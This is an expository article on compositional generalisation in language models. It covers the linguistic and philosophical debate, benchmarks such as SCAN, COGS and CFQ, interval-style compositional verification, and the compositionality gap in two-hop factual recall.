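# Compositional generalisation in language models, and whether safety guarantees can be built from parts

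## What compositionality is, and what a guarantee built from parts requires

A system is compositional when the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of its parts and how they are joined. Linguists and philosophers use the word mainly for meaning. A speaker who knows the words and grammar of a sentence can work out what it means without having heard it before. Computer scientists use the word for programs and proofs, where an engineer verifies modules one at a time and then draws a conclusion about the finished program.

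Both uses are relevant to language models, neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers want to know whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar material. They also want to show that a model is safe by examining its parts, since nobody can test the whole model on every input. Success at recombining words would not settle the safety question, because a model may do it flawlessly and still have no internal parts that a proof could start from.

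### The principle for language

As *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó, 2008) spells out the principle, what a phrase or sentence means is determined by what its parts mean and the way they are put together, "and nothing else besides". *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) illustrates this with "the kitten sleeps quietly". One function combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten" into a meaning α, another combines the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" into β, and a third combines α and β into the meaning of the sentence.

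Linguists usually assume that each step in building a sentence's meaning has access only to the meanings of the immediate parts. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" mean exactly the same thing, no later step can depend on which noun was the subject, because the shared meaning doesn't contain that information. Idioms are the usual exception to compositionality, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

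The principle can also be satisfied trivially. If every expression counts as its own meaning, any language is compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes a subtler version, due to Zadrozny. For any assignment m of meanings to strings, however irregular, one can always construct a new assignment μ in which μ(s) is itself a function. This function gives the meaning of s followed by t when applied to μ(t), and the old meaning m(s) when applied to the string s. The new assignment is compositional and preserves all the old meanings, but somebody could learn μ by heart and still not know what any of the expressions mean. So the principle has content only once something independent determines what counts as a part and what counts as a meaning. The same caution applies to neural networks, because an analyst can divide them into parts in endless ways,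 most of them useless.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. These networks consist of simple units, each of which sums the activity it receives over weighted connections and changes its state accordingly. The network learns by adjusting the weights. On the older, classical view, thinking is computation over structured symbols, much as in an ordinary computer.

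Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that connectionism could not be right about the mind. The traditional argument for structured symbols assumed that people can in principle understand unboundedly many sentences, which connectionists denied. The paper therefore used a weaker premise, called systematicity, which says that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas a traveller can learn any one line of a phrase book without learning the rest. Inference is also systematic, since people who conclude P from "P and Q and R" also conclude P from "P and Q".

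The classical view explains this by treating the thought that John loves the girl as built from John, loving and the girl by a general rule. A mind that has these parts and the rule can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with a network that has one node for each whole thought. Such a network could have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". An engineer could include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory must explain the mechanism that enforces it.

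This left connectionism with a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, it cannot explain why thought is systematic. If it has structured representations and operations that respect their structure, it is just a classical symbol system built out of units, and connectionism becomes a theory of how that system is implemented. They had no objection to that outcome, though they expected the movement to lose many of its fans as a result.

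Connectionists replied by building structured representations that did not look like classical symbols. The clearest example is Smolensky's tensor product, from *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Each role in a structure gets a vector (a list of numbers), and so does each filler, the item that occupies the role. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a grid that binds the filler to the role. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

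Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence, without its verb, serves as a small example. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1).

- "John loves the girl" binds John to agent and the girl to patient. The two grids add up to one with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).
- "The girl loves John" swaps the bindings, and the sum has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

We can find who does the loving by multiplying each row by the agent vector, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the agent vector's squared length. The first grid gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together make John's vector, (1, 2). The second gives (3, 1), the girl's vector. No single number in either grid stands for John, but his vector can be recovered exactly, and it is the same in both sentences.

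Smolensky's method can recover any filler exactly only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If each role vector has two numbers, at most two roles can meet this condition. As more roles are added, the recovered fillers gradually mix with one another.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that the original argument was logically flawed. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned from networks with one node per concept to all networks, without exempting those that implement classical symbol systems. If their argument worked, it would show that those networks cannot be compositional either, but everybody agrees that they can be. Chalmers located the mistake in the step from single nodes to distributed patterns. A concept tied to one node can only be on or off, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate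 the same nodes, but a pattern spread over many units can vary with the role its concept plays.

This refutes the impossibility claim but leaves the demand for an enforcing mechanism more or less intact. Chalmers himself granted that flexible patterns allow compositional meaning without ensuring it, and Smolensky's grids are systematic because Smolensky designed them that way. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed the models offered in reply and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Nobody designs the bindings in a language model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and researchers have to investigate what structure results. Nefdt and Potts think that large models arrive at partial compositional analyses this way in at least some instances. Their claim is about some models on some inputs, so it has to be checked case by case.

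### Behaviour, mechanism and generalisation

Checking is difficult partly because "compositional" can describe different things. Nefdt and Potts distinguish people who carry out the computation in a linguist's analysis from people whose inputs and outputs merely look as if they did. "Better late than never" can be analysed word by word, but a speaker may well have memorised it whole.

For language models, the corresponding distinction is between behaviour and mechanism. A model shows *compositional behaviour* when its outputs match what combining the parts by rule would give, regardless of how it produces them. It has a *compositional mechanism* when it computes the parts internally and then combines them. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new combinations of parts seen in training.

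Suppose a model has to name coloured shapes, with ten colours and ten shapes. If its training covered all hundred pairs, it could answer perfectly from a table with a hundred rows. Its behaviour would then be compositional on every possible input, even though it had no compositional mechanism. If ten pairs were left out of training, a pure table would have no rows for them. This is why tests of recombination, such as those built on command translation and semantic parsing, keep some combinations out of training.

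Passing such a test rules out the table but does not show that the model uses the rule. It might be extrapolating from the most similar pairs in its training data, which may work for these ten and fail on others. A model can also fail the test even though it computes both parts and combines them correctly, if a later stage overwrites the result. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to tell these cases apart.

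### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long. These vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, about a dozen in a small model and a hundred or more in some large ones. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

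Each layer has two main components. *Attention* carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then combines their contents in those proportions. A layer runs several attention units, or heads, side by side. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

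Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Apart from a rescaling step, a layer does this to the vector x of each token:

x becomes x + attention(x), and then x becomes x + MLP(x).

The running vector x is the *residual stream*. Each token has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A component in layer 20 therefore receives the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, and no engineer has decided which directions in this shared space carry which information.

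*Ablation* is the standard way to find out what a component does. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, its average output, or its output on some other input, and looks at how the model's answers change. If the model can no longer identify who loves whom without a particular head, that head matters for the task, at least on the inputs tried. An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence that a component doesn't matter, because another component may have compensated. A replacement value that never occurs in normal running can also cause damage of its own.

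### Specifications and guarantees

A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do, and for which inputs. "For every pair of three-digit numbers, the model outputs their sum" is a specification, but "The model is honest" is too imprecise to be one. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a specification holds, and it comes in two strengths.

Under the stronger kind of guarantee, the output f(x) meets the specification for every input x in a stated set X. Under the weaker kind, f(x) meets the specification with probability at least 1 − ε when x is drawn at random from a stated distribution D. At ε = 0.001, a system that handles a million requests a day may fail on a thousand of them, on average, and still meet its guarantee. It may also fail every time on a particular request, provided that request is rare enough under D. This hardly matters for a typing aid, but it matters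 a great deal when an attacker picks the requests, because attackers do not sample from D.

In program verification, a specification is usually written as a Hoare triple, {P} M {Q}. It means that if module M starts in a state that satisfies the precondition P, it never crashes or gets stuck, and if it finishes, it finishes in a state that satisfies Q (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*). The claim covers every state that M can reach from such a start.

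### Joining two parts

Specifications of this form can be chained. If A takes P to Q, and B takes Q to R, then A followed by B takes P to R, because A turns any input in P into an output in Q, where B's guarantee applies. The rule still holds if A's outputs cover only part of the set on which B was proved correct, as long as none fall outside it.

That fails, for example, when A maps inputs in [0, 1] to outputs in [0, 2] but B is proved correct only for inputs in [0, 1.5]. Each meets its own specification, but this doesn't guarantee that B will be correct when it takes A's output as input. If A doubles its input, then 0.9 becomes 1.8. B may handle 1.8 correctly, but its proof doesn't cover that value.

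There are three ways to repair the argument:

- Prove B correct on all of [0, 2].
- Prove something tighter about A. Its specification allows outputs up to 2, but perhaps it never exceeds 1.2, and then the pair was fine all along and only the proof was missing.
- Claim less about the pair. If A is known to double its input, everything from 0 to 0.75 stays inside B's range.

Combining success rates takes even more care. Suppose A is right on 99% of its test inputs and B on 99% of its own. The pair could still fail every time, because A's outputs might all fall in the 1% that B gets wrong. B's rate has to be measured on the inputs that A actually sends it. If that rate is also 99%, the pair fails at most 2% of the time, which is the sum of the two failure rates.

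Specifications can be true for every input and still omit information needed to predict how the parts behave together. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) starts from the observation that structures often compose while measurements of them do not. It considers systems that link three points, a, b and c, and an observer who records only whether a is connected to c. One system links a to b and another links b to c, so the observer records "no" for both. When the two systems are combined, a is connected to c through b. If the connections are routes for an infection, it can now spread between a and c, although each system alone kept them apart. The observer could not have predicted this from the two correct answers, but could have predicted it from a record of every link.

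Ordinary software avoids most of this because people write the interfaces down. Wu and colleagues verify a hash map, a table for looking up values by key, with one half written in C and the other in a small language modelled on Rust. The C half stores data in an array of ten buckets and calls a function in the other half, hash, to choose one. Each call must meet two conditions. The range passed to hash must not be zero, or the function would divide by zero, and the result must be smaller than that range, or the C code would reach outside the array. The compiler's automatic checks on the Rust-like half cover only certain memory errors and would miss both problems. Wu and colleagues therefore state each condition in a line, verify each half against them separately, and then prove that the linked machine code is safe, even though the halves call each other back and forth.

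That proof relies on conditions that a trained network lacks. The modules interact only through declared function calls, and the programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. Szabó points out that most formal languages are compositional, which is unsurprising because compositionality makes proofs about them much easier. A transformer's arithmetic is just as exact, but nobody has specified what properties the vector passed from layer 11 to layer 12 must have. Applying the rule therefore requires finding the conditions first and then proving that they hold. The general form of this method is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part is correct under stated assumptions that the other parts provably meet. Some researchers now use it to verify neural networks block by block.

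### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any claim about a compositional system, from a score on a translation test to a safety argument for an entire product. The answers are short for the interval example.

1. *What are the parts?* The functions A and B.
2. *What is known of each?* A sends [0, 1] into [0, 2], and B is correct on [0, 1.5]. Both are proofs, and both cover every input in their range.
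3. *What joins them?* A's output becomes B's input, with nothing in between to catch a value above 1.5.
4. *What follows about the whole, and over which inputs?* From the two specifications alone, nothing on any part of [0, 1]. With the further fact that A doubles its input, the pair is correct on [0, 0.75].

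## Command translation and semantic parsing as tests of recombination

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers built the three best-known tests of recombination. They ran them on small networks, each trained from scratch on a single task, so the scores don't describe current language models. Researchers still use the designs, but they still disagree about what a good score proves.

### SCAN: turning commands into actions

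Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.
- "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The language has 13 words and six actions. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can carry out "jump twice" without having seen it before.

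Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, then the leading method in machine translation. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a vector after each word. One such network, the encoder, turns the command into a vector, and another, the decoder, produces the actions from it. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, with five runs each, and focused on the one that did best overall, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over many words).

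This network got 99.7% of the test commands right when it was trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest. It still got about 93% right after training on only 4%. But a random split leaves little that is new in the test set. Even with 2% of the commands in training, all the simple commands that made up the test items, such as "walk around thrice", had also occurred in training, eight times each on average.

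Two other splits were far harder. In the length split, the training set held every command that needs up to 22 actions, and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The overall best network scored 13.8%, and the best variant for this particular split scored 20.8%. Part of the trouble was stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the decoder to continue to the correct length, the 20.8% rose to 60.2%, which still left many errors. (Length causes similar failures in multi-step reasoning tasks such as long multiplication.)

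In the "jump" split, the training set included the bare command "jump" and every command built from the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contained the composed commands with "jump". The best network overall scored 0.08% on this test, and no variant averaged more than 1.2%.

The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.0%, because commands like "walk left" also produce the action LTURN. The network had therefore practised using LTURN often in longer sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". In the encoder, the vector for "run" lay close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means the same direction). The nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, so whatever the network had learned about the other verbs did not carry over. A learner that had found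 the rule would not need 32 examples of it, but accuracy rose only gradually as composed "jump" commands were added to the training set. With 8 of them the best variant for this split reached 38.3% on the rest, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) designed new splits that tested only new combinations of well-practised words. For example, they withheld "jump around right" from training but gave the models ample practice with "jump", "around" and "right". They concluded that the results confirmed and strengthened the original finding.

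### COGS: from words in new roles to new structures

SCAN covers only a sliver of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test to semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

where x₁ is something that is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event whose agent is x₁. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

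The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. In one kind, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test only as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation, because the sentence pattern is familiar and only the word is new to it. Three of the 21 kinds need structural generalisation. In one, training includes phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. In the other two, the test nests clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, while training nests them at most two levels deep.

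On new sentences without such gaps, the networks scored 96–99%. On the generalisation set, a small transformer averaged 35%, an ordinary LSTM 32%, and a bidirectional LSTM 16%. Nearly all the successes were lexical. The networks scored at or near zero on the structural kinds, and a transformer five times as large did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped only with the lexical kinds. Scores varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

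Kim and Linzen counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected formula exactly, so the notation matters. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect scores, and argued that they put the benchmark's validity in doubt, since a network may work out the meaning but fail to produce the formula. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) pointed out that lexical generalisation in COGS amounts to filling fixed templates, which would make even the successes weak evidence of composition.

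### CFQ: keep the parts alike, make the combinations differ

SCAN and COGS use hand-picked gaps between training and test data. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-picking with a measurement. Its dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with database queries. A program generated every question from 443 rules and recorded which ones it used. The individual rules are the *atoms*, and the ways they combine are the *compounds*.

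For example, the training set could contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The same verbs, names and question patterns appear equally often in both sets, but in different combinations.

To measure this, let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The similarity of the two sets is

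C = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

and the divergence is 1 − C, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. Suppose there are only two compounds, with shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in the test. With α = 0.5 the divergence would be 0.40, but with α = 0.1 it is only 0.15, because both compounds did occur in training. The low α makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurred at all and much less on how often.

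A search procedure then builds splits with the largest compound divergence it can find, about 0.7 for CFQ, while holding atom divergence to 0.02 or less. Keysers and colleagues also rebuilt SCAN this way. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
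| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Across the splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%. The most common mistake was to drop part of the question. For example, when asked "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best system left out "female".

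This is probably the most useful of the three results because it shows how performance changes with the distance between the training and test combinations, not just whether the network generalises. The same network can score almost perfectly or fail almost completely depending on that distance, so a score reported without it is hard to interpret.

### Five tests instead of one

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, thought a single task score was too blunt for another reason, which is that "compositional" covers several abilities. They built an artificial language of string operations, in which "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. They then separated five questions:

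- *Systematicity*: can the network combine two known words that never occurred together in training?
- *Productivity*: can it handle sequences longer than any in training?
- *Substitutivity*: does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- *Localism*: does it work out the smaller pieces first? The test compares the network's answer to the whole expression with its answer when it has to process "swap F G H" and "repeat I J" separately and then append the results.
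- *Overgeneralisation*: when the training data contain exceptions to a rule, does the network apply the rule to them anyway, as children do when they say "goed"?

The last question reverses the usual scoring, since a wrong answer on an exception counts as evidence that the network has learned a rule. Localism is the most directly relevant to proofs built from parts, because if a network's answer for a piece changes when the piece is inside a longer expression, a fact established about the piece alone does not carry over to the whole.

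Hupkes and colleagues also observed that any network that succeeds outside its training set must have learned some parts and some way of combining them. The important question is whether these match the parts and rules used to build the task. A network may divide "jump around right" in a way no linguist would and still produce the correct output most of the time.

### Training for recombination, and scaling up

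Lake and Baroni ended their 2017 paper by suggesting a way to get networks to learn rules. The approach, called meta-learning or learning to learn, trains a network on many small languages governed by similar rules and rewards it for performing well on the next one. If "jump" means JUMP in one exercise and WALK in another, memorising its meaning is useless, and the network does better if it takes the meaning from the examples at hand and applies the shared rule for "twice".

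In 2023 the same two researchers published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* in *Nature*. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) describe the *Nature* paper as evidence that networks can achieve human-like systematicity when optimised specifically for compositional skills.

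Such training rewards recombination directly, so success shows that a network can acquire the skill, but not that ordinary training on text produces it. This only partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's earlier demand for a mechanism that enforces systematicity, because the pressure to recombine comes from the exercises the researchers chose, and nothing ensures that the skill extends to rules outside that family. Even a network that matched human performance perfectly would violate a specification that requires the correct output every time, because people make mistakes with instructions.

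Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued in 2025 that scaling can lead to compositional generalisation, but their paper belongs to a line of work that attaches conditions to the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) summarise these conditions in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*: each part, or combination of parts, must have some chance of appearing in each position, and the combinations must be varied enough. Size alone did little in the small experiments that varied it, including Kim and Linzen's test of a larger transformer. An and Du found almost no difference between one layer and ten on a SCAN-like task, and Pruthi and colleagues saw similar trends in models of three and twelve layers. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't refute the claim about scale, but they do suggest looking at the data first.

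### What counts as a new combination

Pruthi and colleagues tested recombination with chains of simple functions, which they call modules. A transformer receives the names of several modules and a string of six letters, and must output the result of applying the modules in order. *Direct* models learn from final answers only, while *step-by-step* models also learn to write out the result after each module. Both are tested on module sequences that were absent from training.

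In one experiment, the modules were six random one-to-one lookup tables that replace every letter with another. Direct models scored zero on unseen sequences of modules, even with only two, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. When the researchers added a module that leaves its input unchanged and padded the sequences with it, direct models became nearly perfect too.

This happens because padding creates duplicates. "Do nothing, then f, then g" is a different sequence from "f, then do nothing, then g", but both compute the same function. A direct model that has learned the function from one sequence can give the right answers for the other without composing anything. Pruthi and colleagues call this *composition equivalence*.

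Ordinary functions produce duplicates too. For example, suppose one module keeps only the vowels of a string, a second returns its most frequent letter, and a third sorts its letters. Applied to "banana" in that order, they give "a". Taking the most frequent letter first, then sorting, then keeping the vowels also gives "a". The two sequences agree whenever the string's most frequent letter is a vowel.

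To measure the effect, the researchers grouped sequences of such modules into classes, linking any two that gave the same output on at least 1% of a thousand random strings. Direct models scored 4% when no class appeared in both training and test, and 70% when every test class also appeared in training. Raising the cutoff for equivalence from 1% to 95% increased the score on the supposedly non-overlapping split from 4% to 84%, because many partial duplicates of training sequences remained in the test set. Researchers who removed only near-exact duplicates could therefore report 84% as strong generalisation.

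The other factor is *module coverage*, which concerns where each module appeared in training. For each position in the sequence, Pruthi and colleagues compare the share of each module in the test set with its share in training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ P_test(i) · log( P_test(i) / P_train(i) )

They then average D over positions. The average is zero when the shares match, and it grows without limit as a module that is common in some position at test time becomes rare there in training. As the average rose, accuracy fell steadily, this time for step-by-step models too. So a model that writes out the steps doesn't need to have seen the overall function in training, but it still needs to have seen each module in roughly its test position.

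The claim that these two factors decide the outcome rests mainly on experiments with small models and sequential tasks, though there is some evidence from a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model released in 2024, to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when training included other implementations of the test functions, and only a little when it did not. Real programs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

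Pruthi and colleagues recommend calling a test combination new only if it computes something that no training combination computes. This is stricter than the usual check that the sequence itself is absent from the training data. CFQ's compounds are combinations of grammar rules, so high compound divergence doesn't guarantee newness in this sense.

### Measuring structure inside the network

The tests described so far measure only a model's outputs. An and Du tried to predict generalisation from its internal vectors. They started from the homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the way things combine. The logarithm is an example, because multiplying two numbers and then taking the logarithm gives the same result as taking their logarithms and then adding, or log(ab) = log a + log b.

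Let Φ(e) be the network's vector for an expression e. If the network is compositional inside, there should be some operation ⋆ that gives the vector for a combined expression from the vectors for its parts. An and Du train such an operation on the network's vectors and measure how far off it is:

homomorphism error = average distance between Φ(e₁ combined with e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on a SCAN-like task with up to 15 meaningless words inserted into the training commands. As the number of meaningless words grew, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer, unseen commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve predicting accuracy from this error accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. Adding the error to the training objective, so that the networks learned to keep it low, produced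 a modest but statistically significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.023).

The idea is attractive because it would connect behaviour to mechanism without a long list of test sentences, but the evidence is thin. The accuracy being predicted varies by only five points, and every network in the study was small enough to train on a laptop. The study's definition of the combined vector is also a problem. In the version used for training, the target is the average of the two vectors that the operation receives as input, so an operation that averages its inputs would have zero error on any network, including one that had memorised every answer. The error for sequences joined by "then" has the same flaw. The modifier error behind the 73% figure is less affected, since its operation receives only one of the two vectors.

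### The case against splits for large language models

All of these experiments depend on knowing what was in the training set. Nobody outside the developer knows this for a large language model, whose training set includes a large part of the public internet. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) concludes that train-test splits no longer suit such models. A combination that the tester withheld may well have occurred in pretraining, and even a correct answer on a new combination doesn't show what rule, if any, the model found.

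One proposed test is to show the model every example and ask for the rule. Each input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, so there are 16 strings. Each output is a 4×4 grid of dots and stars, and each letter determines four of the 16 cells. The model receives all 16 pairs of string and grid and has to write a Python program that reproduces them.

The score depends on how much the program has to list. A model that notices the structure needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. That makes 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 items. A model that notices nothing can copy out the 16 pairs, at 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 items. Every wrong grid adds 20 items as a penalty. If L is the total, kept between 40 and 320, the score is

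100 × (320 − L) / 280

A program with the ideal 40 items that gets seven grids wrong therefore has L = 180 and scores 50.

Results depended heavily on the layout. When the first letter controlled the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7. Its average fell to 57.1 when each letter controlled a 2×2 block, 27.3 when each controlled a column, and 0.7 when the cells were scattered at random. Merely shuffling which letter controlled which row lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 89.8 to 26.5. The structure is equally simple in every layout, so these models seem to have relied on the order of the text. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

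Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test, which gave models eight example pairs and then asked about unseen strings. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right grid in 87% of cases with the block layout, but its programs for the same layout averaged 1.9. Across models, the two kinds of score were not significantly correlated. Poor programming didn't explain the low program scores, at least for the models they checked. When given the rules in plain English, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned them into correct programs every time.

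The model may still have understood the structure when it scored 87%. Fluent speakers can rarely write down the grammar of their own language, and a network may likewise combine parts internally without being able to describe how. The paper leaves open whether writing rules and producing answers use the same process. Rule generation avoids the leakage problem but measures a different skill from producing answers.

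The program has one advantage over a test score, since anyone can run it on all 16 strings and see whether it is right. But this checks only the program, and the model that wrote it may still answer differently when asked for a grid directly.

### What a high score licenses

Lake and Baroni's successful "turn left" experiment shows how a good average can mislead. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands joined by "and" or "after" in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could do "turn left" alone and "jump right and turn left twice", but it failed on "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the longer command could hardly get wrong.

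An average score can also hide the fact that a model lacks an ability entirely. COGS gives equal weight to its 21 kinds of gap, so a model that was perfect on the 18 lexical kinds and failed every structural sentence would score 18/21, or about 86%.

A model can get a perfect score on a sample of tests and still fail on other inputs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. A perfect score on 1,000 tests therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. In a language the size of SCAN, 0.3% is about 63 commands. The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test, and CFQ's maximum-divergence splits change that distribution.

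In terms of the four questions, the parts are words and grammar rules, which belong to the task. The test is meant to reveal whether the network has matching parts of its own. Usually we know only that the network met each part in training, though sometimes we also know that it handles the part correctly alone. Tests of two-step questions check this explicitly, and use the *compositionality gap* to measure how often both steps are right but the combined answer is wrong. The grammar joins the parts by a written rule, while the network uses whatever method training produced. For the whole, the test gives an estimated success rate for one trained network on combinations drawn from one generator.

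SCAN has only 20,910 commands, so a fixed network can be tested on every one. If it got them all right, that would be a guarantee in the strong sense, though only for a toy language. The grammar of COGS allows clauses to be nested without limit, so no finite test can cover every sentence. Showing that a network is right on all of them would require knowing how it computes its answers.

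## Two-hop factual recall with and without the intermediate step

The shortest compositional questions have only two steps, which makes them useful for studying how a model arrives at an answer. "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" needs one step, or *hop*, from the book to its author, Mary Shelley, and another from Shelley to her birth year, 1797. If x is the book, f maps books to authors, and g maps people to birth years, then the answer is g(f(x)).

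Mary Shelley is the *bridge entity*. Neither the question nor an immediate answer mentions her. The model may have identified her in its layers, or it may have linked *Frankenstein* directly to 1797.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the problem its name in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The gap is a fraction:

compositionality gap = (both hops right, combined answer wrong) / (both hops right)

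The denominator excludes questions where the model doesn't know both facts, so the gap measures only failures to combine them. The gap was considerable in many different models and did not shrink as they got bigger, according to the summary in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024).

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate the gap, which is the share of combined questions a model misses despite getting every hop right. Llama 3-8B got both hops right for 1,029 two-hop questions but missed the combined question in 420 of them, a gap of 41%. With four hops the gap was 59%. For GPT-J-6B, an older model, the gaps were 56% and 81%.

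A gap this large is evidence that Llama 3-8B does not answer by running the same two lookups one after the other. If it did, it would have got all 1,029 questions right.

Two researchers at Brown University measured the gap on a wider mix of tasks in a 2025 study, which they revised in May 2026. Some tasks were factual, such as going from a song to its artist to the artist's birth year, or from a product to its company to the company's headquarters. In others, models had to translate a word's opposite, add 10 to a number and double the result, remove a word's last letter and spell the rest backwards, or name the colour produced by a shift in hue.

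The prompts gave a few worked examples, each with only an input and a final answer. For the song "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer was 1935, the year of Elvis Presley's birth. The model had to infer the task from the examples. The researchers left out instructions because naming the two steps might push the model towards taking them. The gaps were:

| Comparison | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
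|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest and largest | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, smallest and largest | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |

So size helps here, unlike in the 2022 result, though each increase helped less than the one before. Adding an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." narrowed the gap a lot for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but a clear gap remained overall. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from trouble working out the task.

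In the last two rows, the second model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The DeepSeek pair is the fairer comparison because R1 and V3 share a base model, and the gap between them fell by only ten points. GPT-4o and o4-mini differ in too many other ways for us to attribute the whole drop to written reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models may well do better.

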